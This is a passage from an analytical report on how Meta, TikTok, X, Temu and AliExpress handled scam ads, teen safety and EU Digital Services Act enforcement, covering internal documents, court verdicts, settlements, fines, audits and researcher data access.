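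That would be a reasonable way to use limited staff, but money also played a part. In May 2025, staff found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind them. Another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads. Stone said these figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

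Human review made the problem worse. When software flagged an ad from one of the top Chinese agencies, Meta kept showing it until a person had checked it, which could take days or never happen. Meta had introduced this check to protect honest advertisers from the software's mistakes, but staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

Horwitz tested these weaknesses himself. He told agencies working with Meta's Chinese partners that he wanted to break the rules, then bought ads promising a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta began approving the ads within 20 minutes, and they reached over 20,000 users. Its AI tool suggested alternative wording, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" One reporter's purchase doesn't establish how common such ads are, but it confirms that the loopholes described in the documents existed.

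### Fines, revenue and the cost of verifying advertisers

In November 2024, Meta's staff compared the revenue from scam ads with the fines the company could face for not removing them. They considered fines certain and expected them to reach up to $1 billion. Higher-risk scam ads were bringing in $7 billion a year, and staff concluded that this revenue would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement with regulators.

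Meta would not lose the full $7 billion by banning these ads, because other advertisers would buy the space. In the simple auction above, a ban lowers the price from $6 to $4, a loss of a third. If this held for all higher-risk scam ads, Meta would lose about $2.3 billion a year. Even if a ban saved Meta $1 billion a year in fines, to break even it would also have to keep about $1.3 billion a year in revenue from users and advertisers who would otherwise leave.

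Stone said Meta fights scams because neither users nor legitimate advertisers want them. Yet Meta has told investors that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue". Both statements can be true if Meta accepts some lost revenue to control scams but keeps the loss small. According to the documents, its leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this is company policy.

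Verifying every advertiser's identity would be a more thorough measure. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion a year based on 2024 revenue. Staff believed they could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks. Google had already verified more than 90% of its advertisers, but Meta chose to verify advertisers only where the law required it.

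The threat of large fines changed Meta's behavior in Taiwan. Regulators first asked the company to verify financial advertisers and respond to reports within 24 hours, but were not satisfied with the results. They then required Meta to verify all advertisers and threatened to fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta earned about $342 million a year in Taiwan from ads that broke its own rules, so fines for 1,900 ads would have cancelled out that revenue. Staff calculated that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying, and Meta complied before the deadline.

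Taiwan's government says investment scam ads fell by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. In Meta's own tests in markets with compulsory verification, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. Taiwan's larger figures cover only two kinds of scam. Verification probably caused only part of those declines, because Taiwan also introduced its own scanning software and a public reporting portal during the same period.

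Meta's software showed the blocked ads to people in other countries, and staff wrote that the revenue and the harm would move there too. A national rule can therefore protect a country's own residents while increasing harm elsewhere.

Making Meta pay for scam victims' losses might change its incentives more than occasional fines do. Meta estimated that such rules in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion, about nine times the fines it expected for scam ads.

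Stone said verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other measures. According to IBTimes UK, verified advertisers accounted for 55% of Meta's advertising revenue in 2024 and 70% by late 2025, and the company wants to reach 90% by the end of 2026. If Meta meets this target, it will have changed course considerably since the documents were written, though scammers could still be among the unverified advertisers who provide the remaining 10%.

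Several plaintiffs have sued Meta over scam ads. *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms* (Lennett, 2026) describes a case brought by the Consumer Federation of America. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the state's case, which also accuses Meta of helping to create the ads. The Federation's case relies heavily on the Reuters stories, so it adds little independent evidence unless the court makes Meta hand over more documents. The European Commission has also questioned Meta about scam ads.

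### Removing the ads that regulators search for

Meta's Ad Library is a public, searchable database of the ads on its platforms. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to check how well the company dealt with scams. Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for, repeated those searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. They wrote that they wanted to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within months, the staff could go days without finding any.

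A Japanese legislator told the press that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not require verification. Meta then added the method to a "playbook" for other countries, including the United States, India and Brazil. In the playbook, Meta also advised staff to offer voluntary verification about a year before an expected law and then ask for more time.

Stone said there was nothing misleading about this, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point, since each deletion meant one fewer scam, but regulators could no longer rely on their searches to show how many scams remained. For example, if a country has 10,000 scam ads and 500 of them contain words that regulators search for, deleting those 500 would remove only 5% of the scams, but the regulators' searches would find none.

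This is a failure in the means of oversight, the third kind of control considered here. Regulators could avoid it by drawing their own random sample of ads without telling the company which ones they will check.

### Research on teenagers at Meta

The court cases against Meta mostly concern children's safety and users' privacy, not scam ads. US states sued Meta over children's safety after the Wall Street Journal published the "Facebook Files", a 2021 series for which the former employee Frances Haugen supplied internal documents. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* summarises the main findings. In a 2019 slide, researchers wrote that Instagram worsened body image issues for "one in three teen girls". Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced them to Instagram.

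These figures are based on teenagers' own reports, so they cannot establish how much harm Instagram caused, but they do show that Meta's staff saw a possible problem. In May 2021, a few months before the series appeared, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said research suggested the app's effects on teenagers' mental health were "quite small".

Meta also ran a study better suited to finding causes. In 2020, its researchers and the survey firm Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to court filings described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta then ended the project, and staff said the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results.

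This concern is plausible, because people who have heard that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. But Meta could have run a better study if it wanted to know the answer, and instead it called off further work. Meta responded to the filings by saying that the plaintiffs had interpreted its documents selectively, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk accuses Meta of leniency* (2025). It gave the same reply to testimony by Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, reported by KOAA, that an account could commit 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation before Instagram suspended it on the 17th.

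More documents appeared in early 2026 at a trial in Los Angeles. One read, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Another set a target of 40 minutes of use per person per day in 2023, rising to 46 by 2026. A business can set such a target without intending to harm anyone, but managers who must meet it have a reason to resist features that shorten people's visits.

The trial also produced evidence on whether safety tools work. The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement* reports that only 1.1% of teenagers used Meta's daily time limit when it was optional. In Project MYST, an unpublished study of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, Meta and the University of Chicago found that time limits and supervision had little measurable effect on compulsive use. A company can therefore offer many safety features that hardly change how people use its service.

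### TikTok, Snap, YouTube and X

TikTok's files show the same pattern more explicitly. When the company introduced a tool that asked teenagers for a passcode after 60 minutes of use, their daily use fell by only about 1.5 minutes. Valinsky (2024), in *Sealed TikTok court documents show time limit tool effectively did nothing*, reports that managers judged the tool by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. A project manager wrote that the "goal is not to reduce the time spent". TikTok said the complaint quoted misleading passages and took outdated documents out of context.

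Employees also testified that an internal investigation found children aged 13 to 15 in 112,000 TikTok Live videos in January 2022, according to NPR's *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (2026). The investigators found that TikTok received "significant revenue" from gifts to livestreams that broke its rules. In 2018, managers left questions that might reveal users' ages out of a survey because the answers could have shown that the company was breaking a children's privacy law. Leaving out such questions makes underage use harder to control. TikTok told NPR that trial lawyers had "cherry-picked" this material, and no jury has heard it yet.

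New York's attorney general alleges that by early 2022, TikTok had developed software to interrupt long runs of videos about depression, self-harm or suicide. TikTok allegedly withheld this protection from about 10% of US users, an estimated 15 million people, to measure its effect on engagement, according to Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges*. One of these users, a 16-year-old boy, died by suicide after seeing many such videos. An internal review allegedly found that the protection had not applied to his account "by design". This does not establish that TikTok caused his death.

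TikTok says that, like most companies, it routinely tests new features. Such experiments are useful but do not need 15 million people. With 150,000 people in each group, TikTok could reliably detect an effect on use as small as 0.01 standard deviations. It would need a much larger group only to detect very rare outcomes, including the harms that make it dangerous to withhold the protection. After the review, TikTok's staff recommended excluding far fewer users, and for a shorter time.

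In 2023, TikTok gave a button that did nothing to some people who tried to reset their recommendations. New York counts more than 63,000 cases across three experiments. A product manager objected that a placebo "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give people control. TikTok says the state has mischaracterised the reset feature.

There is less evidence about other companies. In a lawsuit against Snap, the owner of Snapchat, New Mexico cites former safety employees who described "pushback" from management when they tried to add protections, according to Fortune (2024). Tech Policy Press reports that by late 2022 Snap was receiving about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion (blackmail over sexual images), and that staff thought this was a small fraction of the cases. In its defense, Snap has said that its service differs from traditional social media and puts privacy first.

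In October 2025, lawyers showed a judge internal documents from YouTube and other companies, including discussions of links between their platforms and users' mental health, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). POLITICO's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms* reports that Google said the allegations against YouTube were "simply not true".

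X is not a defendant in the main federal litigation over young users, so it has not had to hand over similar files in that case. The lack of embarrassing documents from X is therefore not evidence that its managers made better choices. This gap also makes Meta look worse than it would if journalists and lawyers had seen every company's files.

### Verdicts, settlements and penalties

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms and had contributed to a young woman's depression and anxiety. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, as KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports. Meta's $4.2 million share equals about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue. The verdict matters mainly as a guide to what juries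 might do in the thousands of similar cases still pending.

Both companies said they would appeal. Meta argued that no single app explains teenagers' mental health, and Google said YouTube is a streaming service, not social media. The jury had to decide only whether the platforms were a "substantial factor" in the woman's harm, and two of the 12 jurors consistently disagreed with the rest, according to WPXI's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about how social media affects teenagers in general. The next Los Angeles case ended without a verdict because Meta settled in October and Snap, the last defendant, settled soon afterwards.

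In August 2026, about a week into another trial, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. PPC Land (2026) calculates that the agreement guarantees about $12.2 billion over ten years and could cost up to $17.2 billion. A separate Texas settlement brings the total to about $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta denied wrongdoing.

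Paying in ten yearly instalments is easier for Meta than paying the full amount at once. The guaranteed instalments are about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. At a discount rate of 10% a year, they are together worth about $8 billion today.

The changes to the platforms may matter more than the money. For users under 18, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists:

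- a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift
- a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and no notifications during school hours or from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
- no visible numbers of likes and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a feed without personalised ranking
- a response within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content
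- an independent auditor with wide access to information inside the company.

Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again after a total of 60 and 90 minutes in a day. But time spent on messages, or on videos of at least 22 minutes, does not count towards the daily limit. Infinite scroll remains, and teenagers get the personalised feed unless they or their parents switch it off.

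Project MYST and TikTok's experience are reasons to doubt that time limits will help much. However, Meta's new limit is on by default, unlike the one that 1.1% of teenagers chose, and teenagers cannot extend it on their own, which TikTok's users could do. How well the limit works will depend largely on whether Meta can identify teenagers. Commercially available age checks, if Meta uses them, may mistake up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults.

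The auditor can look at raw data and report concerns directly to the states, but cannot force Meta to follow its recommendations. An expert quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) says the states will probably have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Parents might therefore never see the data on whether the limits work.

About $5 billion of the settlement depends on Snap, TikTok and YouTube accepting similar rules and, in some cases, similar payments. If they do, Meta pays the extra money and its limits become stricter. Meta says its protections will be fully effective only if its rivals adopt them too. Meta also has a commercial reason to want this, because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead.

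In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a much larger sum, $25 billion, for misleading people about privacy and about how it handled misinformation and hate speech. The case arose from Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles. The jury found more than 43 million violations of the state's consumer protection laws because it counted some misleading statements once for each of New Mexico's 2.1 million residents, Boston 25 News reports. The penalty averages about $580 per violation, below the maximum of $5,000.

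Meta plans to appeal and may well get the amount reduced. Its lawyers say the state never proved that any resident heard the statements or suffered harm from them. In the August agreement, 48 other states settled their Cambridge Analytica claims for $459 million in total. New Mexico's case covered more than Cambridge Analytica, but the gap between the two amounts shows how much a penalty can depend on how a court counts violations.

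A separate New Mexico case concerned the sexual exploitation of young people and harm to their mental health. A jury awarded $375 million in March. The Los Angeles Times article *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* reports that a court has ordered Meta to pay $942 million and make its platforms safer.

| Case | Cost to Meta | Compared with 2025 revenue ($201 billion) |
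|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | $4.2 million | 0.002% |
| New Mexico, child safety | $942 million | 0.5% |
| Settlement with the states (without Texas) | $12.2–17.2 billion over ten years | 6–9% |
| New Mexico, privacy and content moderation | $25 billion | 12% |
| Fines Meta expected for scam ads | up to $1 billion | 0.5% |

Only the last row concerns scam ads, so the larger penalties do not directly change whether removing those ads is profitable, though they might lead Meta's managers to expect larger penalties in future scam cases. Meta's $1 billion estimate predates all these judgments.

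### Whether these cases threaten lawful speech

Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs in Los Angeles avoided it by suing over design features such as autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick, who is no admirer of Meta, argues that this distinction between design and content is false. He reasons that if every video on Instagram showed paint drying, nobody would become addicted, however the app was designed, so the harm must come from the content. He warns that any website, even a small one, could now face lawsuits over its "design" if it ranks, recommends or arranges posts.

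Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled in November 2025 that companies could be liable for the design itself if it exposed users to harmful content, according to ZDNet Korea's *美 법원 "SNS 청소년 중독 소송, 정식 재판 간다"*. At the trial, jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos the woman had seen.

Masnick's example shows that design needs interesting content to do harm, but it doesn't show that design has no effect. Suppose two groups of teenagers can watch the same videos, but one group also gets notifications at 2 a.m. If that group sleeps less, the notifications caused the difference. A company can turn them off without removing any posts.

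His argument is much stronger about ranking, because a platform that ranks posts chooses between different people's speech. If a court punished a platform for recommending lawful videos about dieting, the company might hide everything on the subject, including advice from people who have recovered from eating disorders. Most terms of Meta's August settlement avoid this problem because they limit time, notifications and like counts. The agreement also requires content controls for eating disorders and self-harm, where the risk to lawful speech is greater.

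The $25 billion penalty against Meta in New Mexico, which the company calls a "tax on speech", came from a case mostly about Meta's own statements. Companies do not usually have a right to mislead their customers. The jury rejected the claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19. Counting a misleading statement once for every resident of a state could still lead companies to publish less about their safety work, which would give outsiders fewer claims to check.

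## What regulators, auditors and researchers have been able to inspect

Lawsuits usually give access to a company's files only years after staff wrote them. Under the DSA, the European Commission can demand documents from a very large service and run its own tests without waiting for anyone to sue. It opened its first formal investigation in December 2023. Since then it has fined X, Temu and AliExpress a total of €870 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

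### Verification and missing advertisements at X

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the 183-page decision, which covers three breaches.

One concerned the blue tick, which Twitter used to give account holders only after checking their identity. X kept the tick but sold it to subscribers, who could remain anonymous. The Commission calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application, too little to establish who somebody is. X also ranked subscribers' replies higher, so an impostor could pay to look authentic and reach more people.

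X's archive of advertisements was also hard to use. Users had to choose one country, one advertiser and a period for each search, so they needed to know advertisers' names beforehand. They could not search by the text of an ad or by who had paid for it. Every report, even an empty one, took 3 minutes and 20 seconds to arrive because the search tool checked for updates exactly 100 times at two seconds each. Reports on 1,000 advertisers in all 27 EU countries would have taken 1,500 hours.

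The archive was also incomplete. A French research institute found that it contained only 58% of the ads X had shown to a sample of French users in 2023 and 2024. The missing ads probably came largely from suspended or deleted accounts. If so, the archive was least useful for studying fraud, since fraudulent advertisers are especially likely to lose or abandon their accounts.

The third breach was X's failure to give researchers proper access to public data. As of May 2024, X had rejected 95.8% of their applications.

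These breaches were fairly easy to prove, because anyone can time a search or compare an archive with the ads people saw. The Commission called them "self-explanatory". Fabbri expects that cases about addictive design may need investigative methods the Commission did not use here.

### Test purchases at Temu and staffing at AliExpress

To investigate the Chinese marketplace Temu, the European Commission had an independent organisation buy and test products from the site. A "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child, according to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Customs and market surveillance authorities had also found high rates of illegal products in the categories tested.

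Test purchases can prove that a marketplace sells dangerous goods, but they can show how common such goods are only if the testers choose products at random. If testers pick the ten most suspicious chargers out of 10,000 and eight fail, anywhere from 0.08% to almost 100% of the chargers could be dangerous. The Commission's announcement does not give exact percentages or the selection method.

The EU fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 for an inadequate risk assessment, so the fine did not depend on an exact figure. In its 2024 assessment, Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, and did not properly examine how its recommendations and payments to influencers could spread illegal products. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said it did not reflect the current state of its systems, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million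 Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*.

On 20 July 2026, the Commission fined AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, €550 million, the largest DSA penalty so far. Vimal (2026), in *EU fines AliExpress €550m*, reports that AliExpress had not accounted for the gap between the number of its moderators and the amount of content they needed to review. It had also overestimated how well its systems detected and removed illegal products.

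A company that overestimates its detector can greatly underestimate how much it misses. If a marketplace has 100,000 illegal listings and believes it catches 95% of them, it expects to miss 5,000. If it actually catches 70%, it misses 30,000 and may have hired far too few people to find them.

According to Mondaq, sellers could easily get around AliExpress's product checks, and the company did not properly enforce its penalties against sellers who broke the rules. In the European Commission's own tests, AliExpress often promoted illegal products to shoppers before removing them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said that "scale is not an excuse" in *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

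The fines come to about €1 per monthly EU user for X, €2.70 for Temu and €5.30 for AliExpress. Together, the fines total just under $1 billion. Meta's staff had expected fines of up to that amount for scam ads alone, and had still concluded that the ads would bring in more.

### Preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta

Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană constată preliminar că feed-ul „For You” al TikTok încalcă prevederile* describes several preliminary findings that the Commission made against TikTok over its "For You" feed on 6 November 2026. TikTok can still answer them. When someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, for example, TikTok's software treats this as interest and recommends more of them. The Commission believes that such "rabbit holes" can worsen anxiety and eating disorders, and that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce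 it.

TikTok users can press a "not interested" button, but the Commission found that this may not change their feed, because the software gives priority to how long they watch. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, TikTok responds mainly to a user's impulsive self, even when the thoughtful self has objected. According to Báo Gia Lai's *EU yêu cầu TikTok điều chỉnh thuật toán*, the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' choices and less to viewing time, and to test its algorithm regularly. TikTok says the findings are inaccurate and misrepresent how its platform works.

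Outsiders could test part of this claim by creating two groups of accounts that watch the same weight-loss videos, pressing "not interested" in only one group, and comparing the later recommendations. It would be much harder to find out whether the recommendations made anybody ill.

The European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll and autoplay in February 2026 and to the same features on Facebook and Instagram in July. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*.

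On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect people from scam ads. Millions of these ads had generated billions of views in the EU, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* reports that Meta had named scam ads as a risk in each of its first four yearly risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram, yet the risk stayed largely the same. The Commission also found that Meta had not done enough to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk.

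A senior EU official called Meta's existing measures "easily circumventable", according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads*. European consumer groups found in a study that Meta rejected nearly 43% of their reports of illegal ads, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*.

Meta rejects the findings and points to the 159 million scam ads it removed in 2025. The risk to users could stay the same even if Meta's enforcement improved. If scammers submitted twice as many ads and Meta let through half as large a share, the same number would reach users. But Meta's internal documents weaken this defence. They describe measures that worked in tests but that managers shelved or limited, partly because of the cost.

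### How long the cases take

The European Commission publishes a dated list of its enforcement steps. The table below combines that list with later announcements and rounds to whole months.

| Case | Opened | Months to preliminary findings | Months to outcome | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite's rewards | April 2024 | – | 3 | Binding commitments |
| Temu's risk assessment | October 2024 | 9 | 19 | €200 million fine |
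| TikTok's ad archive | February 2024 | 15 | 22 | Binding commitments |
| X's ticks, ad archive and data access | December 2023 | 7 | 24 | €120 million fine |
| AliExpress's illegal products | March 2024 | 15 | 28 | €550 million fine |
| Meta's reporting and appeals tools | April 2024 | 18 | 31 | Binding commitments |
| Meta's handling of children under 13 | May 2024 | 23 | – | None yet |
| TikTok's addictive design | February 2024 | 24 | – | None yet |
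| Temu's product checks and moderation | October 2024 | 25 | – | None yet |
| Meta's addictive design | May 2024 | 26 | – | None yet |
| Meta's scam ads | April 2024 | 31 | – | None yet |
| TikTok's "rabbit holes" | February 2024 | 33 | – | None yet |

The Commission fined Temu 10 months after issuing preliminary findings, AliExpress after 13 months and X after 17. At the same pace, a decision on Meta's scam ads would come between October 2027 and May 2028, three and a half to four years after the case began.

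Services can change almost completely in that time. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, and in December 2026 X still had weeks left to make the resulting changes. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew more than twelvefold between November 2023 and December 2026. While the Commission was investigating Meta, the company disbanded the team that dealt with banned Chinese ads and gave language models about half of its requests for human review. A regulator may therefore judge a system that the company has already replaced, as Temu said in its defence.

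A long investigation also gives a company time to earn money from the practice under investigation. Meta estimated that its most obvious scam ads brought in $7 billion a year worldwide. If a quarter of this came from the EU (an invented share), they would have earned about $4.5 billion there in the 31 months before the preliminary findings. Banning them might have cost Meta only a third of that, or $1.5 billion, because other advertisers would have bought the space. A fine the size of AliExpress's would be less than half of that $1.5 billion, although the legal maximum for Meta is about $12 billion.

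TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for tasks such as watching videos, is the exception. In April 2024, the Commission opened a case and announced that it intended to order the rewards suspended while it investigated. TikTok suspended them two days later, and by August it had made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The rewards were new, few people depended on them, and TikTok could remove them without redesigning its main app. Collingridge thought control was easiest in this situation. Infinite scroll is much more important to TikTok's business, so threatening to suspend it would probably not have worked as quickly.

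### What the companies did after the decisions

No independent auditor has yet confirmed that any of the three fined companies has fixed its breaches.

X must improve its ad archive, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop prohibiting them from collecting it automatically. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, considered X's plan insufficient overall, mainly because of its audit arrangements. The European Commission still accepted the plan in July 2026 after clarifying several points that X must consider, according to its *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an audit. It has also challenged the fine in court. In January 2026, the Commission opened another investigation into X over its AI assistant Grok and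 its recommender systems.

The Board also had doubts about Temu's plan. It called the measures "partially adequate" and said they lacked detail, but the Commission accepted them in October with additional instructions, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas acepta el plan de Temu para frenar la venta de productos* (2026). Temu must use reliable metrics to check whether its measures reduce illegal products, and examine how its recommendations and its sellers' tricks may spread such products. It has four months to do this, and an outside audit will follow.

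Three weeks later, the Commission issued new preliminary findings against Temu, which could lead to another fine. The earlier fine was for assessing its risks badly, while these findings concern what Temu does about them. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* describes ineffective product checks, weak moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions.

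AliExpress said it would appeal, calling its fine disproportionate and arguing that the Commission had ignored its improvements, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026). PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* (2026) reports that the company had until 20 October to submit a plan. If it met the deadline, the Commission should decide on the plan by about 20 December.

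Meta and TikTok have avoided DSA fines so far, partly by agreeing to change some of their tools. In December 2025, TikTok committed to show complete ads, including their links, in its ad archive and to update it faster. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made Meta's promises about reporting illegal content binding. People will need at most two clicks to reach the reporting form, instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. They will also be able to explain an appeal in their own words and attach evidence. Meta must remove "emotionally manipulative language" from the process, such as prompts urging people to consult a lawyer before reporting.

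This is an improvement, and anyone can check whether Meta has made it. But shortening the form took 31 months, and an easier form helps only if Meta acts on the reports it receives.

### Independent audits

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large services to pay for yearly audits and sets rules meant to keep the auditors independent. Their fees may not depend on the result, and they may not audit the same service for more than ten years in a row or sell it related services in the year before or after an audit.

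However, the company still chooses the auditor. Suppose a firm earns €1 million a year from auditing a platform and could keep the contract for ten years. A harsh first report puts €9 million of future fees at risk, even though no single fee depends on the result. A regulator could remove this incentive to be lenient by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on the companies.

Auditors give a separate conclusion on each duty, and under the Commission's detailed rules one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A service that breaches one duty gets the same overall opinion as one that breaches thirty. To tell them apart, readers have to check the conclusion on each duty, and even these may depend on the auditor and the company's own definition of a "reasonable" measure.

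The audits seem to have contributed little to the fines. The Commission's case against X drew on the company's answers, independent studies, interviews with experts and its own tests. Its list of the main evidence against Temu includes risk assessments, the company's answers, information from third parties, test purchases and official product checks, but no audits. Audits may still have led companies to fix problems before the Commission became involved. Meta's case is less encouraging because, if the Commission is right, the company's scam problem stayed about the same even though it had to undergo yearly audits.

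Audits are more likely to work when auditors have something definite to check. An auditor can establish whether X's archive now contains 58% or 98% of a random sample of ads, but would find it much harder to judge whether TikTok has taken proportionate measures to protect users from sadness.

### Researchers' access to data

Researchers used to get much of this data without a legal right to it. According to Fabbri, Twitter's programme for academics provided ten million posts a month, and X later offered one million to the few applicants it approved. X approved nobody before 26 January 2024. Other researchers could get at most 1,500 posts a month for free or pay up to $5,000 for more. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists had used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

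If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, 1,500 random posts contain about one or two violations, too few to study, while a million contain about 1,000. But a company that selects the posts could make its service look better or worse than it is.

X rejected some applicants solely because they were based outside the EU, although they wanted to study risks inside it. It also rejected some projects because it said they did not concern systemic risks, but the Commission thought they did.

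Other companies besides X have made access difficult. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's procedures left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. By then, the Commission had issued such findings about four platforms. Incomplete data can be worse than a refusal, because researchers may publish wrong results without realising it.

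Access to internal data is newer. The detailed rules for it took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok*. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using them to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites. After only a year, it is too early to say how useful this access will be.

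Researchers have also gone to court. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) recalls that a German court granted Democracy Reporting International access to X data to study possible manipulation around the Hungarian elections. Lawsuits are expensive and may take longer than an election campaign, but this one shows that researchers don't always have to wait for the Commission.

### Appeals bodies

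In the first half of 2025, independent appeals bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the Commission's figures. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

The figure suggests that the platforms' own complaints systems leave many mistakes uncorrected. That would be unsurprising at Meta, which did not let people explain their complaints. The figure does not mean that half of all moderation decisions are wrong, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, and some reversals happen by default when a platform fails to send the disputed content to the appeals body.

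There are far too few appeals to control moderation as a whole. At the rate recorded in the EU's database in September 2026, platforms impose 1,800 restrictions about every seven seconds. An appeal can restore someone's account if the platform accepts the ruling. Appeals would improve oversight more if platforms had to search for similar mistakes whenever they lost a case.

### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

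According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, all these tools should apply to ChatGPT by January 2027 because the Commission designated it a very large search engine in August.

The DSA has no category for AI assistants. It defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", which covers ChatGPT because it can search the web to answer a question. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million monthly EU users OpenAI declared are only those who used its search function. ChatGPT will probably search the web if someone asks about yesterday's election result, but it may answer from the model alone if someone tells it about feeling lonely.

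It is not yet clear how far the stricter duties cover such conversations. The DSA requires a search engine to assess risks from its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. Erkul Dayanc (2026) reports in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* that the Commission says it can examine related systems "where applicable". Under a narrow reading, inspectors could study how ChatGPT chooses its sources but would learn little about how it talks to a teenager in distress.

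Researchers will also be able to see less of what happens on ChatGPT than on a social network, where posts are public. They can ask ChatGPT their own questions, but they cannot see what it tells other people. To learn how often it gives users dangerous medical advice, vetted researchers would have to ask for internal data, and OpenAI would have to protect its users' privacy. OpenAI will find it easier to keep a public archive of ads, which it must also do now that it is bringing advertising in ChatGPT to Europe.

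### The UK's Online Safety Act

Britain's approach is more detailed. Under its Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom publishes codes of practice listing specific measures, and a company that follows them counts as having met the corresponding duties. This makes it clearer to companies what the law requires, but gives them less reason to try measures that are not in the codes. Ofcom can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

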